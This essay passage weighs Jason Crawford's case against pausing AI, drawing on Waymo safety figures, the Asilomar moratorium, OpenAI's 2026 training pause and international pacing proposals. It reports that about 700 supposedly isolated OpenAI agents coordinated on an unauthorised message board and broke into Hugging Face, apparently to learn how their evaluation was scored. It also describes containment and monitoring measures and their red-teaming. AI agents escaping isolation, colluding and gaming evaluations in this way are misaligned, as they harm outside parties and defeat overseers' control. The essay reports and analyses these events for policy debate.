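Crawford hopes AI will follow the model of self-driving cars. In the *Manifesto*, he cites a study in which Waymo, the leading company, had 92% fewer injuries and 88% less property damage than human drivers. Those percentages come from insurance claims, so they are not directly comparable with the crash figures published in 2026.

By Waymo's own count, its self-driving cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026) over 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). The 82% reduction implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. An independent study found a smaller advantage on a different measure. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and people had 4.06,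 over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

The measures differ, but they all favour Waymo by a wide margin. Raw crash counts can mislead. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. Single cases are also hard to judge. In January 2026 a child stepped out from behind a parked car into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 miles an hour, which braked and hit the child at 6. Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14, with more than five times the energy, since the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. Crawford reported the estimate but said he would wait for the full investigation.

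In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company paused its driverless service nationwide. Such situations are rare in ordinary driving, and an AI model that passes its tests may likewise fail in situations nobody tested.

The suspension complicates Crawford's contrast between self-driving cars and nuclear power, because regulators can halt a company's service even in the industry he holds up as a model. Even so, Waymo kept adding cars and miles, so the technology did not stall.

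## Whether AI risk can be met without slowing AI down

California could suspend Cruise after one accident because the accident injured one person and left everyone else free to study it. People who want to slow AI down fear that they won't get the same chance to study and respond to AI's worst accidents. Crawford wants development to continue while people work on the dangers, so his approach depends on people being able to find those dangers in advance or survive them and learn from them.

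### How hard the problem is

A reader who replied to Crawford's plea on LessWrong wanted solutions as much as he did, but thought AI development might still have to stop. The reader distinguished optimistic solutionists from pessimistic ones. Optimists think almost any serious attempt at safety will work, and that mistakes will be mild enough to allow trial and error. Pessimists think safe AI is possible but very hard. They expect the first ten ideas to fail for complicated reasons, see no simple and safe way to test whether a system is safe, and think one mistake anywhere could doom humanity. Optimists can therefore go ahead while paying attention to safety, but pessimists may want to halt development until someone knows how to do it safely, or to let one very careful institution proceed while governments ban anyone moving faster.

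The reader therefore calls solutionism a separate axis from optimism and pessimism. This is a problem for Crawford, who says in the plea that people should identify risks to make technology safer, not to slow it down. His definition of solutionism doesn't justify that restriction, because stopping may be part of the solution if learning from accidents is impossible.

The reader also asks what would have happened if fixing nitrogen had been harder. People might have had to ration nitrogen strictly while a large, well-funded programme looked for an answer. The case for stopping is stronger for AI than it was for wheat, but only if rivals stop too. Crookes could not halt population growth, so every idle year brought the shortage closer, whereas a halt to AI work would stop the source of the danger.

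The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence about how much room for error AI allows. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published that August, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

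A pessimist can point out that the agents did harm without apparently wanting to hurt anyone. An optimist can reply that everyone survived, outsiders investigated, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The incident counts against the idea that almost any attempt at safety will work. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would survive a more capable system's first serious failure.

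### When a pause is part of the solution

Crawford himself praises one pause. The *Manifesto* describes how some of the first researchers to work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, realised that they could create dangerous pathogens. They called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments until experts could meet. The experts met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and defined risk levels, with safety procedures for each. The US National Institutes of Health based its guidelines on their recommendations and praised the scientists' "exemplary responsibility".

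Yet when a reader of the 2023 essay objected to pausing AI, Crawford agreed in the comments on Roots of Progress that it would be bad to stop or "pause" development. He doesn't explain how this differs from the Asilomar moratorium, but his account of Asilomar suggests a possible answer. The researchers stopped particular experiments because of a danger they could describe, and they stopped only until a meeting that had a definite purpose. The delay did little harm, since the technique had not yet left the laboratory. And because researchers had called for the moratorium themselves, no new agency was needed to enforce it. A general call to stop AI until it is safe has none of these features, and nobody could say what would end the pause.

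OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 came close to the Asilomar model. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) and a review before each step from research to staff use to release.

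This supports Crawford's view that safety is engineering work, and the pause did not turn into a ban. But OpenAI had already announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its training for two weeks, and about a month later it had to stop again. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, so anyone who distrusts Crawford's reliance on researchers' judgement has the same reason to distrust this pause.

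A longer pause would help only if researchers could make progress during it. In a comment exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, one side saw little reason to think that dramatic gains in controlling AI were close. The other replied that companies in a hurry were making careless mistakes they could avoid by thinking more about how to apply what they already knew. METR's October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, supports the second view. When METR began testing, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for success. OpenAI now monitors all such runs of its most capable models, so extra time can help even without a scientific breakthrough.

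Competition makes it hard for one company to take that time. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatories. They warned that the companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) identifies the Hugging Face break-in as the trigger for the statement. According to Huxiu, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed it, whereas the 2023 moratorium letter came from outside the leading companies and achieved no pause.

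The signatories want the option of slowing down later. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and object only to far more extreme acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

Crawford could support developing such tools for the same reason he supports seat belts. Another reader of his plea suggested a small first step, software to help developers easily report how much computing power a training run had used. Someone replied that the main companies probably tracked this already, and didn't see how a reporting tool would prevent everyone's death. Enforcement is the larger difficulty for Crawford, because countries that don't trust each other would want to check that nobody was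 cheating, and the obvious ways to check are the licences and worldwide tracking of computing power that he rejects.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, the United States and China would temporarily pause frontier research while the industry builds safeguards. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses of AI.

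Neither group is defeatist in Crawford's sense, because both think people will be able to solve the problem. Kokotajlo's group would end a pause on a set date, while Scher and colleagues would wait until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Someone would have to establish when that was true, which comes close to the demand for proof of safety that Crawford thinks could stall AI for decades.

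On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed a middle course in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

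Under this plan, as at Asilomar, development could continue once the safety work was done. But companies would need to agree on what safety work is adequate and how to measure a model's abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Both men had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so even people who want a way to slow down have not agreed on how to tell when to use it.

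### Whether the danger can be forecast

In his exchange with Collier, Crawford says the progress movement tends to invoke "Knightian uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that can't be quantified. Its members often refuse to estimate "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Collier also dislikes the number, because it can give a false sense of rigour and because two people discussing it may have different outcomes in mind, such as human extinction and a future in which AI confines people to Earth. But she doesn't accept that the danger is unknowable, because most of the arguments are based on existing technology and how it might perform over the next few years or decades.

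Deep uncertainty is also a poor reason to carry on as before. Treating ignorance about a danger as evidence of safety is a mistake that a commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen* calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". Someone who didn't know how safe AI was would worry more than an optimist and less than a pessimist. Crawford avoids the fallacy, since he supports precautions against risks he can't quantify. But when he opposes a pause, he too is making a forecast, because he assumes that the precautions will be ready before a fatal mistake.

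Forecasts also matter for differential technology development. Collier points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea, once thought people might need to build AGI faster to protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford takes this as a good example of how hard it is to predict which technology will be the dangerous one. Collier prefers the example of the biologist Kevin Esvelt, whose projects include germicidal ultraviolet light and the DNA screening and wastewater monitoring that Crawford also supports.

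Crawford looks forward to the ultraviolet light too, because it could nearly eliminate respiratory disease. But protection against misaligned AI is hard to separate from AI itself. A method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful, and so encourage companies to build stronger models.

Crawford wants supporters of steering to be specific, but Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives three reasons why specific warnings about superintelligence are hard to produce. If people can already describe a route to catastrophe, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster it predicted. Anyone who knows a detailed route has good reason not to publish it. These are fair reasons not to dismiss a warning for being vague, but accepting them would also make a false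 alarm hard to refute.

Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He expects science to find some eventually, and superintelligence to find them sooner. Making AI obedient would not remove this danger, because a doomsday cult could still use an obedient system.

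Like Crawford, Nielsen thinks people who accept the danger can still be optimists. He calls denying the risk foolish optimism, like that of a cancer patient who might "choose optimism" and carry on as if nothing were wrong. A wise optimist, in his view, works to overcome the risk. He wants to accelerate safety, including kinds the market won't supply, along with AI's capabilities, and calls this "coceleration". The order of inventions matters, since a missile shield has a different effect if it arrives before the missiles. But he thinks some recipes for catastrophe might defeat every defence. The only protection then would be to hold back the research that leads to them, which is a serious exception to Crawford's preference for letting development continue.

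In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers the possible downsides of such protection. She borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamists want a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, while "stasists" value stability and control. Toner thinks some AI safety ideas are stasist, including licences for training advanced models and the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be better. Her least favourite example is a paper in which Bostrom imagines an invention that would destroy civilisation by default, and concludes that protection against it would require constant worldwide surveillance.

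Toner doesn't think this makes the danger less real. If AI killed people or took away their power to decide, the future would not be dynamic, however many inventions the machines produced. But preventing that by concentrating power in a few hands would not make the future dynamic either. She favours transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits and technologies that defend against other technologies. She also values open models, but wants some caution before anyone releases the most advanced ones. Most of this would suit Crawford. Toner admits she has no full solution, and says that if an invention as dangerous as the one Bostrom describes exists, humanity is probably finished. But she suspects that many other dangers depend on how society handles them, and she objects to treating them all as if only total control could help.

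### Too much safety, too soon

Other critics think Crawford already concedes too much. The reader who complained of "too much safety too soon" wrote that the systems of 2023 were not superhuman and had almost no control over anything. The reader also objected to the wrong kind of safety, such as the rules European officials were then drafting, and argued that developers would never proceed if they stopped until someone guaranteed that AI would do what people intended. Crawford largely agreed, but he credited nuclear engineers with very good safety work, such as building containment units, and blamed only the approval system.

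The reader was right about guarantees, but the point about control is out of date. In March 2026, Crawford wrote that some software developers had started letting agents write all their code. He was running three or four agents at a time himself. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. That makes the case for safety work much less premature, though it doesn't justify every rule people proposed in 2023.

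In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) objects to any slowdown. He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so he believes slowing it will lead to deaths. He calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the ideas he opposes. He also believes that more technology can solve every material problem, which is close to the techno-solutionism that Crawford rejects.

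Andreessen is right that delaying AI would do harm, but he leaves out the harm it could prevent. Suppose that a year's delay would cause five million deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. On average, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 million ÷ 8 billion, or one in 1,600. Someone can still reject a delay because they think it would barely reduce the risk, but they have to estimate the reduction, which they can't do if they refuse to discuss p(doom).

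*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a stronger case that delay would sacrifice a lot of progress. If AI comes to drive nearly all innovation, pausing it today would be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies too. This is a powerful argument against a long or open-ended halt, but a much weaker one against a pause of a few weeks to repair containment. A technology that important could also do more damage if it went wrong.

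The complaint about the wrong kind of safety is harder to answer. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. According to Huxiu, Mark Zuckerberg made a similar objection on the day *Pacing the Frontier* became news, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it. Other critics suspected leading companies of trying to change the rules to protect their position. Toner shares the worry about concentrated power, so people can take AI risk seriously without dismissing that worry.

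Crawford accepts that safety work can be both too weak and too burdensome, if people concentrate on minor risks or adopt measures that reassure the public without protecting it. One commenter on the 2023 essay thought this was already happening, because talk of future catastrophes drew attention away from biased systems, lost jobs and the use of artists' work without permission. Collier adds that campaigners can't control how strongly the public responds to a warning. She traces the fear of nuclear power in the 1970s partly to reasonable concerns about nuclear weapons, and thinks the overregulation that followed was a terrible mistake.

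Public opinion seems to support Crawford's claim that dismissing AI risk is bad politics. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that set out to discourage AI regulation with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, Brockman and others. Less than three weeks before the November midterm elections, the fund reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while groups that favour AI safety had become major funders. Donations are an imperfect guide to what voters want, but Hashim and Irwin also describe an electorate that wants AI regulated. By the end of November, Brockman was proposing limits on AI.
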